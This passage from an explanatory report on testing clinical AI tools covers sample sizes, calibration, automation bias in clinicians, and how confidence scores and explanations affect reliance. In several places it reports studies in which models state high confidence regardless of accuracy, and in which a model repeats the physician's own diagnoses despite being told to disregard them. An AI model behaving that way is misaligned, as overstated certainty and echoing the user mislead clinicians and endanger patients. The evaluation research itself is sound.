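The intraclass correlation ρ measures the similarity between results for the same case. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results for different cases and 1 if they are identical.

*First, do NOHARM* uses 11 versions of each of its 100 cases, and the correlation between results on versions of the same case (ρ) is between 0.5 and 0.85. The 1,100 tasks are therefore equivalent to only about 116 to 183 independent cases. If a tool made no severe errors on any of them, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its severe error rate at roughly 1.6% to 2.6%, compared with 0.3% for 1,100 independent cases. *First, do NOHARM* accounts for this by resampling each case with all its versions when it calculates uncertainty. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, does the same for any test with grouped items.

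Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated the standard error (the usual measure of an average's uncertainty) for a reading test with several questions about each passage. Treating the questions about each passage as a group made the standard error three times as large. This correction needs enough groups, and *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50. A test with 20 cases and 50 runs of each would produce 1,000 outputs but fall short because it has only 20 groups.

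Miller also shows what repeated runs can achieve. With n cases and K runs per case,

variance of the average score = (B + W ÷ K) ÷ n

where B is the variance between cases and W is the average variance between runs of the same case. More runs reduce only W ÷ K, while more cases reduce the whole expression. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both parts for 16 models on 99 programming problems. Repetition could narrow the confidence intervals by at most 23%, and by only 14% for the median model. Medical cases may differ, but two or three runs of each were enough to estimate the two variances, so a tester can check this cheaply.

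### Reporting the worst run as well as the average

Repeated runs still help find errors that appear only some of the time. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) found that answers vary between runs even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely next word. A doctor usually asks only once, and the answer may be worse than the average.

Worst@k is the average, over all cases, of the lowest score among k runs drawn at random from those available. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) and *Bridging the Knowledge-Action Gap by Evaluating LLMs in Dynamic Dental Clinical Scenarios* (2026) both calculate it from 10 runs per case, the first using 60 cases and the second 74 dental cases. Suppose a tool scores 0.9 on nine runs of a case and 0.1 on the tenth. Its average score on that case is 0.82. Three runs drawn at random have a 30% chance of including the bad one, so Worst@3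 averages 0.66, and Worst@10 is 0.1. Because the figure falls as k rises, testers need to report k.

For severe errors, the share of cases with at least one such error in K runs is easier to interpret. Suppose a tester runs 100 cases 10 times each and finds severe errors in 20 outputs, or 2%. If two cases fail every time, 2% of cases are affected, and a developer can study those two. If 20 cases fail once each, 20% are affected, and running each case only once would probably reveal about two of them. A doctor who asks one question has a 2% risk of getting a severe error in both situations, if the cases represent the clinic's work.

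Ten runs can also miss an intermittent error. If a tool fails on a case in 10% of runs, ten runs have only a 65% chance of showing the error. The formula for n gives 29 runs for a 95% chance.

### Testing more of the high-risk cases

Serious errors often cluster in a few kinds of case. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models on the same set of clinical questions. Each of the 15 worst questions led more than half of the models to make a high-risk error, and the worst led 33 models to make one. A test without these questions would have made the models look much safer.

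Testers can include more high-risk cases and then weight the results by how common those cases are in practice. In an invented example, 5% of the questions a clinic's AI assistant receives concern high-risk patients, such as those on blood thinners. The tester randomly samples 200 high-risk and 200 routine questions from the clinic's records.

| Group | Share of real questions | Tested | Severe errors | Rate |
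|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 5% | 200 | 12 | 6% |
| Routine | 95% | 200 | 1 | 0.5% |

The raw total is 13 errors in 400 questions, or 3.25%, which greatly overstates the clinic's rate. The weighted rate is

(0.05 × 6%) + (0.95 × 0.5%) = 0.775%

This figure is very uncertain because more than half of it comes from a single routine error. A simple random sample of 400 questions would have estimated the overall rate slightly more precisely. But it would have included only about 20 high-risk questions, probably with one or two errors among them, which is too few to show that the assistant is dangerous for this group. Enriched samples are best for learning about the high-risk group, but the clinic still needs a large sample of routine questions if it wants a reliable overall rate.

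Weighting also requires knowing how common each group is, so it can't correct a test made up of questions that earlier models got wrong.

### Choosing a comparator

Whether a severe error rate of 1% is acceptable depends on what would happen without the tool. NOHARM's "do nothing" adviser is a reasonable comparison if patients would otherwise wait months for advice, but it is too lenient if a specialist is available the same day.

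An unaided clinician is a stricter comparator, but the tester has to define "unaided". In NOHARM's randomised study, physicians in the comparison group could search the internet and use medical reference works, but not AI tools. A clinician working only from memory would be an unrealistic comparator for most clinics.

For a hospital deciding whether to buy a tool, the best comparison is usually current practice, including any software its staff already use. The tester should score both on the same cases by the same rules. In the study of poisoning records, physicians made 1.38 errors per record, compared with 2.31 for GPT-5.1. Most of the gap came from omissions (0.68 for physicians against 1.45 for the model), while fabrications were about equally common (0.28 against 0.24). Counting only fabrications would have made the model look as good as the physicians.

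Comparison with current practice can also make a tool look better. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) cites a trial with 39,849 visits in which clinicians with access to AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. The researchers detected no harm from the AI's advice. If half of the visits involved clinicians with access, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate of harm at about 1 in 6,600 visits, assuming that the researchers noticed every harm and that visits to the same clinician were independent.

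Comparing two error rates takes more cases than finding one error. A simplified version of Miller's formula is

n = 7.85 × V ÷ δ²

where n is the number of cases given to both tools, δ is the difference to detect, and V is the variance of the difference between their scores on a case. The factor 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. To distinguish a severe error rate of 2% from one of 1%, a tester needs about 2,300 cases if the tools' errors are unrelated. If they tend to fail on the same cases, with a correlation of 0.5, about 1,200 are enough.

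Clinical studies are often designed to detect much larger differences. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, a protocol for a study in Rwanda, compares community health workers' referral decisions with a language model's. It assumes that the workers are right in 73.3% of cases, the figure for general practitioners in an earlier benchmark, and expects the model to do 15 to 20 percentage points better. The protocol calls this assumption conservative because the workers may be less accurate than the practitioners, which would make the real difference larger and easier to detect. By the formula above, about 100 cases would be enough to detect a 15-point difference if the two sets of decisions were unrelated.

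A sample of that size can answer the study's main question, but it can't rule out a 3% rate of dangerous referrals. Smaller studies are even less able to rule out rare errors. *A comparative analysis of large language models*, which compared three chatbots' information on mouth cancer, calculated that it needed at least 30 evaluations to detect a medium-sized difference in experts' ratings. Even if 30 independent answers contained no dangerous errors, the true rate could still be nearly 10%.

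## How often do clinicians catch the errors, and how is that measured?

Developers and hospitals often respond to concerns about AI errors by saying that a clinician reviews every output. This safeguard depends on clinicians catching the errors, which needs testing. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) calls the clinician the "final filter" and warns that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers. In experiments so far, the share of wrong outputs that clinicians followed has ranged from about a quarter to four-fifths.

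Besides automation bias, AHRQ lists two habits that make plausible errors hard to catch. People look less critically at information that fits what they already believe, so a doctor who suspects a migraine may only skim a note that says "migraine". People also struggle to think past an obvious solution once they have seen it. Workload adds to the problem, because hospitals often buy these tools to save time and careful checking uses up some of it.

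### The standard experiment

Researchers take a set of cases with agreed answers and prepare an AI output for each, some correct and some containing a known error. Clinicians work through the cases without knowing which outputs are wrong. Scorers then grade the clinicians' final decisions without knowing what each clinician saw. The choice of comparison for these results determines what the experiment measures.

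| What the comparison group sees | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Correct outputs only | The damage that the errors do, compared with a perfect tool |
| No AI outputs | Whether the tool helps or harms overall, at the error rate used in the test |
| No AI outputs, while the tool runs unseen in the background | How often clinicians make the tool's mistakes without its influence |

Clinicians and software can find the same cases difficult, so a physician may make the same error as the software without seeing its suggestion. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians saw live diagnostic suggestions in some consultations, while in others the software produced suggestions that nobody saw. When the suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) where it was displayed and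 19 of 47 (40%) where it was hidden. Displaying the suggestion may therefore account for only about 17 percentage points of the 57%, and that difference was not statistically significant.

### A trial with flawed ChatGPT advice

Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025 and reported it in a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could, if they wished, consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual sources.

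Half of the physicians received the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three other physicians, who did not know which group each participant was in, scored the answers for the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. The secondary measure was whether the participant's top diagnosis was right.

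| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in 3 of 6 cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14 points (8 to 20) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18 points (10 to 27) |

These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the unadjusted gap of 14 points in top diagnoses would be about 29 points on the cases with errors. Under the same assumption, physicians in the flawed-advice group would still have been right in roughly 62% of those cases, so they often resisted the bad advice or never read it. NEJM Clinician, a summary service for doctors, reports that about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the errors was probably larger.

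Every participant had taken the 20-hour course, so the trial can't show whether the training helped, only that it did not remove the problem. The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether physicians given flawed advice did worse than they would have alone. A follow-up trial has examined warning cues as another remedy.

### Errors in draft replies to patients

Many doctors now use AI to draft replies to patients' online messages. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI drafts and could edit each one before "sending" it. Four drafts contained errors, and the physicians missed two-thirds of these on average. Only one physician addressed all four.

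Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors as a misspelt drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug. Ketoacidosis is a life-threatening complication of diabetes, and only five of the 20 physicians flagged that error. A misspelt drug name may be harmless if the patient can still recognise it, so a single miss rate for all four errors combines very different risks.

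At least 65% of the physicians missed each error, but only 35% to 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. So at least a fifth of the physicians edited a draft but left the error in. A hospital that treats edits as evidence of careful review would have counted these replies as carefully reviewed.

After the exercise, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use. Opinion surveys like this are common in pilot projects and cheap to run, but this one would have given the hospital no warning. Nobody in the simulation wrote replies without a draft, so some physicians might have missed the signs of ketoacidosis even without the AI.

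### Wrong suggestions in medical imaging

Imaging researchers have studied automation bias in more detail, partly because a scan can be read twice under different conditions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The suggestions were right for all of the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

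*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) tested mdbrain version 4, a commercial product that marks possible aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst) on brain scans. Nine radiologists read the same 20 scans with and without the software, at least four weeks apart. In half of the scans, the software had marked at least one harmless spot as an aneurysm. The researchers measured how often readers rated these spots "certainly not" an aneurysm, the most confident correct answer.

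| Experience of readers | Mammogram rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammogram rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Harmless spot firmly dismissed, no AI | Harmless spot firmly dismissed, AI marked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments, but in the mammogram study even the very experienced radiologists gave the right category less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The aneurysm study had three readers at each experience level, so each percentage comes from 30 ratings, and one unusually cautious expert could have changed the bottom row noticeably.

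The false alarms also led the inexperienced readers to recommend a follow-up MRI for 21 of the 30 marked spots, compared with 9 when they read the same scans without the software. Two radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up a marked spot for legal reasons even if they doubted it. A clinician can therefore recognise an error and still act on it, and a test that records only the diagnosis would not detect this.

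But the same software raised the inexperienced readers' sensitivity, the share of real aneurysms they found, from 69% to 100%. Their specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 81% to 66%, although the drop was not statistically significant. Readers at all three levels of experience were also faster on average with the software. Whether finding more aneurysms justifies more false alarms depends on how dangerous a missed aneurysm is compared with an unnecessary scan.

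Every AI error in that study was a false alarm, which gives the reader a specific spot to check, whereas a missed finding leaves no mark to question. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on a July 2026 study from Nottingham in which ten readers examined 60 mammogram cases while cameras tracked their eyes. For cancers that the commercial AI tool had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. They also looked less closely at these images when they had AI. A meeting abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, *Automation bias in action*, which appears to describe the same experiment, gives the readers' median experience as 14 years, so long experience evidently did not protect them from the tool's omissions.

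False alarms had the opposite effect in Nottingham, where readers' specificity on those cases rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. The tool attached a suspicion score to each mark, and a low score may have reassured readers who would otherwise have recalled the patient. Everyone read the images without AI first, so the order could also have contributed. Specificity of only 21% without AI suggests that these normal mammograms were unusually difficult, which is another reason not to expect the same benefit in routine screening.

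### Measuring reliance

The simplest measures are two acceptance rates, the share of correct outputs that clinicians accept and the share of wrong outputs that they accept. Both are needed because a clinician can get a perfect score on either one without checking anything, by accepting every output (100% on the first) or rejecting every output (0% on the second).

Signal detection theory, a method for studying how people tell signals from noise, combines the two rates into separate measures of discrimination and bias. Let H be the acceptance rate for right advice and F the acceptance rate for wrong advice. The function z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Then

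d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The first measure, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is called sensitivity. Here it means the clinician's ability to tell right advice from wrong advice, not the share of cancers found. A d′ of 0 means the clinician accepts right and wrong advice equally often. The second measure, c, is the response bias. It is negative when the clinician tends to accept advice and positive when the clinician tends to reject it.

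Suppose a clinician accepts 90% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice. Since z(90%) is 1.28 and z(60%) is 0.25, d′ is about 1.03 and c is −0.77. She can partly tell right advice from wrong, but she leans strongly towards accepting any advice. The table compares her, as clinician A, with two invented colleagues who use a tool that is wrong in 5% of cases.

| Clinician | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | d′ | c | Cases with an accepted error | Cases with right advice rejected |
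|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 1.03 | −0.77 | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| B | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 | 1.5% | 28.5% |
| C | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 | 1.5% | 9.5% |

Clinician B accepts half as many errors as A but rejects three times as much good advice, because he is more suspicious but hardly better at telling right from wrong. Clinician C accepts as few errors as B without rejecting so much good advice, because she is better at telling the two apart. A hospital that tells its staff to "be careful with the AI" may hope to make clinicians like A perform like C, but make them perform like B instead. It could not tell which had happened if it measured only how often they accept wrong advice.

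The calculation for A's remaining errors is

remaining errors = share of outputs that are wrong × acceptance rate for wrong outputs = 5% × 60% = 3%

In 1,000 cases, the tool makes 50 errors and A accepts 30 of them, so 3% of all cases remain wrong. Review removes only 40% of the tool's errors.

The true figure could be higher than 3%, because A may reject a wrong diagnosis and then choose another wrong one. She also rejects right advice in 95 of the 1,000 cases. If she then decides wrongly in a third of these, she adds about 32 wrong decisions, slightly more than the 30 errors she accepted. Rejecting a correct sentence in a scribe's note may only mean some extra typing, so the same acceptance rates can have very different consequences for different tools.

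Neither acceptance rate shows whether the advice changed anyone's mind, so some researchers record the clinician's own answer before showing the AI's. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) did this with 46 physicians. Physicians switched to the right answer 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and the model was right, and kept the right answer 64.6% of the time when they were right and the model was wrong. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. A tool can thus improve average accuracy while leading clinicians to abandon some correct answers, helping some patients and harming others.

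A tester should also measure behaviour separately from stated trust. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. The same paper contrasts this result with a 2025 study in which Küper and colleagues found that 223 dermatologists relied little on AI overall.

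The format of the output also seems to affect how often physicians accept errors. In the radiology experiment *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians followed a wrong diagnosis 25% to 31% of the time when the model answered in its standard format. When it gave a list of possible diagnoses, they followed a wrong one at the top of the list 63% to 80% of the time. An acceptance rate measured with one screen design may therefore not hold after the vendor changes the design.

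### When clinicians leave out good advice

The opposite failure is *under-reliance*, which means ignoring or overriding a correct automated output. An early trial suggests that it can cancel out much of a tool's benefit. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 25 of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 in late 2023. The physicians with access had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those using only conventional sources, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

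The randomised study in *First, do NOHARM* tested a newer model on specialist-level questions. Its 101 US physicians each wrote management plans for six of the benchmark's cases. They could use conventional sources without AI for two cases, a chat window with GPT-5.4 for another two, and any resource they liked for the remaining two. The order of these conditions varied between physicians so that practice would not favour any one of them. Researchers scored the 606 responses against the benchmark's lists of appropriate and inappropriate actions.

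Physicians scored modestly higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but even with this help they scored lower than many AI systems working alone. Some physicians hardly used the chat window, and those who used it sent an average of only 1.8 messages per case. Sending more messages was not associated with better plans. In many cases, GPT-5.4's output included an appropriate action, such as a test or a follow-up visit, that the physician left out of the plan.

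The researchers calculated how plans would have scored if physicians had added every one of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own. These combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or GPT-5.4's answers. Taken literally, this means the physicians would have scored better by accepting every recommendation than by choosing among them as they did. That is plausible for an average score when most of a tool's severe errors are omissions, because the physician's own ideas fill some of the gaps. The higher average is less reassuring for a patient whose plan includes a dangerous recommendation from the model.

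Some of the omissions may also reflect physicians' writing habits more than their judgement. The automated grader was strict and often counted an action as missing if a plan only implied it. A physician who always tells patients when to come back might not write that down, while a chatbot usually does. The study also included no planted errors, so it measures whether physicians use good advice but provides little evidence of how well they reject bad advice.

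### Does it help to think first?

A common suggestion is that clinicians should form their own view before they look at the AI's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared this order with the reverse in a trial with 70 physicians, held between December 2024 and January 2025. The system was a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its analysis with the physician's, point out disagreements and criticise both. One group saw the model's analysis before answering. The other answered first using conventional sources, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and could revise them.

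Physicians who consulted the AI first scored 85%. Those who consulted it second scored 75% beforehand and 82% afterward. The 3-point difference between the groups' final scores was not statistically significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher.

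These results do not show that seeing the AI first is safer. The model working alone averaged 87%, so an order that made physicians follow it more closely would tend to raise their scores. With a less accurate model, or on the cases this one gets wrong, the same order could lower them. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, so the trial can't show which order better protects against them. There is some evidence of harm in the group that answered first. After these physicians consulted the AI, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, nearly always by a single point.

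The physician's answer also influenced the model, even though the model was instructed to disregard it in its own analysis. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician answered first, compared with 3% when the model answered first. A doctor who types "I think this is gout, do you agree?" may therefore get back her own opinion in more confident language. A simple precaution is to have the software analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answer, and to show the result only after the doctor has committed to an answer.

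### How far the results apply to a real clinic

In most of these experiments, the outputs were wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. They were wrong for 22% of the drafts in the message study, 30% of the test mammograms in Cologne, and half of the cases given to Qazi and colleagues' flawed-advice group. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, criticizes the Cologne study for its high error rate and adds that the study's "AI" was simulated, so the results show how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from a machine.

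A high error rate in a test predictably distorts the overall score, but testers can partly correct for this by reporting results for right and wrong outputs separately. In the Cologne study, inexperienced radiologists were right 79.7% of the time after right suggestions and 19.8% after wrong ones. With 30% of suggestions wrong, as in the study, this averages out to about 62%. With 5% wrong, the average would be about 77%. This correction assumes that radiologists would treat suggestions the same way at both error rates. People tend to check less when errors are rare, so the real average could be lower than 77%.

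Written cases leave out some of the ways doctors catch errors in a consultation, such as noticing that a patient looks grey or asking her again about her allergies. The conditions can also be easier than in practice. Participants know they are being studied, and Qazi and colleagues allowed an average of 12.5 minutes per case, with no patients waiting. It is hard to say which of these differences matters more, so an acceptance rate from a simulation could be too high or too low for a given clinic.

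The samples of both clinicians and errors are small. Biro and colleagues studied 20 physicians but used only four faulty drafts, and a fifth draft with a more obvious mistake could have changed the miss rate considerably. Adding physicians would make the rates for those four errors more precise but wouldn't show how physicians respond to other errors. Testers therefore need to vary the planted errors as well as recruit more clinicians. Ideally, they would prepare a right and a wrong version of each case and give each version to half of the participants, so that they don't mistake a difficult case for a persuasive error.

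A more realistic experiment is possible but requires many reviews. Suppose 30 clinicians each review 100 outputs, of which 5 are wrong. This takes 3,000 reviews and produces 150 decisions about wrong outputs. Decisions by the same clinician resemble each other, and with a modest correlation of 0.1, the 150 decisions give about as much information as 107 independent ones. If clinicians accept 60% of the errors, the margin of uncertainty is roughly 9 percentage points either way. If half of the outputs were wrong, each clinician would meet the same five errors in only 10 outputs, and 300 reviews would be enough. But the smaller experiment would give clinicians little time to get used to a tool that is nearly always right.

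## Do confidence scores, explanations and citations help a reader spot a wrong answer?

Developers often add a confidence score, an explanation, a coloured warning or a link to a source to help readers judge an output. Such a signal helps only if it differs between right and wrong answers and changes what the reader does. A score of 95% on every answer fails the first condition, and a warning that clinicians habitually click away fails the second. In signal detection terms, a useful signal raises d′ (the ability to tell right advice from wrong), while one that makes readers trust all advice more, or all of it less, only shifts c (their overall tendency to accept advice).

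### Confidence scores

A tool is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The table shows 1,000 answers from a hypothetical tool.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 528 | 88% | 7 points |
| 80% | 300 | 204 | 68% | 12 points |
| 60% | 100 | 45 | 45% | 15 points |

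The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each band:

expected calibration error = Σ (answers in band ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − confidence|

Here it is 0.6 × 7 + 0.3 × 12 + 0.1 × 15 = 9.3 percentage points. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* uses this measure with ten bands and also reports calibration bias, which is average confidence minus average accuracy. Bias shows whether a tool is overconfident overall, but it can be zero if overconfidence in one band cancels underconfidence in another.

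*Selective answering* means showing an answer only if its score passes a threshold. With a threshold of 90%, the invented tool would show 600 of its 1,000 answers, and 12% of those would be wrong, compared with 22% overall. It would withhold 151 wrong answers, but also 249 right ones. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) notes that a score alone doesn't determine the threshold or guarantee an error rate among the accepted answers. The tester has to choose a threshold on one set of cases and check it on another.

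A well-calibrated confidence score can still fail to help a reader spot a wrong answer. If the developer relabelled the three bands as 88%, 68% and 45%, calibration would be perfect, but the tool would still rank its answers in the same order and the same 72 errors would remain in the top band. *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA* (2026) reports that temperature scaling, a common way to recalibrate a model, achieves good calibration with little computation but doesn't improve discrimination between right and wrong answers. The new labels might still make a reader more careful, since 88% sounds less safe than 95%.

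### Where the confidence figure comes from

The simplest way to look for wrong answers is to ask the model how sure it is. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure*, GPT-4o rated its confidence at 8 or higher for 232 of 237 answers. Withholding the other 5 would have removed 4 of its 71 errors and raised its accuracy from 70.0% to 71.1%. The difference in confidence between right and wrong answers was statistically significant (p = 0.03) but too small to help a reader tell them apart.

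*Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* found at most a very weak correlation (0.124) between stated confidence and accuracy. Grok rated its confidence 10 out of 10 for 69% of its answers, and GPT-4o mini rated its confidence 9 for 84%. These models are old, but *When Confidence Fails* (August 2026), which used 500 medical questions, reports a similar problem. Accuracy fell as the researchers made the questions more uncertain, and the models' confidence still did not match their accuracy. Some models kept answering confidently when the right option was missing.

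Another way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask it the same question several times and measure how often its answers agree. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* used this method on models including o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini Pro. All were overconfident, in the sense that they consistently repeated wrong answers, though larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones.

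Repetition can also raise confidence without making it more trustworthy. A model that has learned an outdated dose, for example, may give it every time. *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives* tested models on estimating where in the brain a patient's seizures began, and calculated confidence from how narrowly each model spread its probabilities over the possible areas. Combining repeated answers raised average confidence by 35% over a plain prompt, but high confidence did not guarantee a correct answer.

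A second model could catch such an error if it learned the right dose. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes feeding the answer to another model and measuring how unlikely the words are according to that model. A simpler check is whether two models give the same answer. In *Fusion-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025), diagnoses on which GPT-4 and Claude 3 agreed were right 91.3% of the time on one dataset and 77.6% on another.

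*A Semi-Automated Annotation Workflow for Paediatric Histopathology Reports Using Small Language Models* (2026) shows that comparing two models' answers can miss errors. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 each extracted 3,600 items from 400 reports on children's tissue samples. Both were right on 2,304 items and gave the same wrong answer on 504, so they were wrong on 18% of the items where they agreed. A reader without the reference standard couldn't have told these wrong answers from the right ones.

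Models make the same mistakes partly because they resemble each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed more on wrong answers when they came from the same company, and also when they were more accurate. Better models may therefore be less useful as checks on each other than their accuracy suggests. In an October 2026 test outside medicine, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

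Few medical studies would reveal any of this, because, as Ferreira and Rosa found, only a minority report calibration at all.

### Explanations: the dermatology study

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an explanation gives the reader something to check, using 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the study under a new title on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, but the details here come from the December 2025 preprint.

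Each layperson judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. An image model classified 10 of the 12 correctly. Participants saw its prediction and confidence alone or with one of three additions: a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, similar images, or a written explanation by GPT-4V. The table shows how their accuracy changed from their unaided level.

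| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

These changes are in percentage points, although the paper and the press coverage write them with a percent sign. The arithmetic confirms this, since (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) ÷ 12 is about 7.7, the overall gain Xu and colleagues report for written explanations.

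The gains and losses grew together, with the loss between 1.6 and 1.7 times the gain in every row. This suggests that explanations made people follow the AI more often without helping them tell when it was wrong. Written explanations still gave the highest average accuracy, because the AI was right 83% of the time. If the changes in the table stayed the same at other error rates, a written explanation would do better on average than the prediction alone whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. But higher average accuracy can still mean more harm, since calling a melanoma harmless is much worse than calling a harmless lesion a melanoma.

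GPT-4V rarely described features that were absent from the photograph. More often, it cited vague criteria that were only partly present. For example, when the image model mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V's explanation was that one half of the mole didn't match the other. That may well have been true, so a layperson who checked the photograph could have become more convinced of the wrong diagnosis.

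Physicians had the harder task of naming a disease from a single photograph, with dozens of possible conditions. The AI was right in about 79% of cases. Its help raised the accuracy of their top diagnosis by 21.5 points, and its errors barely lowered that accuracy. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resisted bad advice, but the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so their accuracy could not fall much. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have followed bad advice with no change in her accuracy.

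The 320 medical students who did the same task deferred to the AI more than the physicians did, which is better evidence that expertise helps. Written explanations helped the physicians least of the four formats, though not statistically significantly less than the prediction alone. But the explanations did bring physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy, even when the AI was wrong, a benefit that would not have shown up if the study had measured only diagnoses.

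The order of presentation may also matter. When physicians saw the AI's answer and written explanation before making their own diagnosis, the share the study classed as deferential rose by 19 percentage points. But that label is crude because it applied to anyone who was right only when the AI was right. Even without any influence from the AI, a physician with an 11.5% chance of diagnosing a case unaided has a 78% chance of missing both of two such cases.

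### Can clinicians use an explanation to find the error?

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment that randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. The researchers argue that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise flawed advice.

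The detailed figures give that argument little support. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation 30.4% of the time, about as often as those who saw the standard output, which had little or no explanation. They also received better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, compared with 75% for the standard output. When the researchers kept only the cases where the diagnoses and explanations were equally right or wrong in all three formats, the step-by-step format had no significant effect. It still had an advantage when they used all the cases and adjusted statistically for correctness, so it is unclear whether the format itself helps.

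*Fool Me Once?* (2024), an earlier experiment with 85 doctors and medical students, found that written explanations of chest X-ray findings led participants to rely too much on the AI. Combining the explanations with a heat map worked best. Explanations full of mistakes also did harm when the AI's finding was right, presumably because they made readers doubt good advice.

The effect can be severe for beginners. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomly assigned 111 medical students to no explanation, correct explanations, or misleading ones that sounded plausible. The students answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US licensing exam. These figures come from a news report on the trial by Solan (2026), in *Study*:

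| Measure | No explanation | Correct explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 21% | 23% | 9% |
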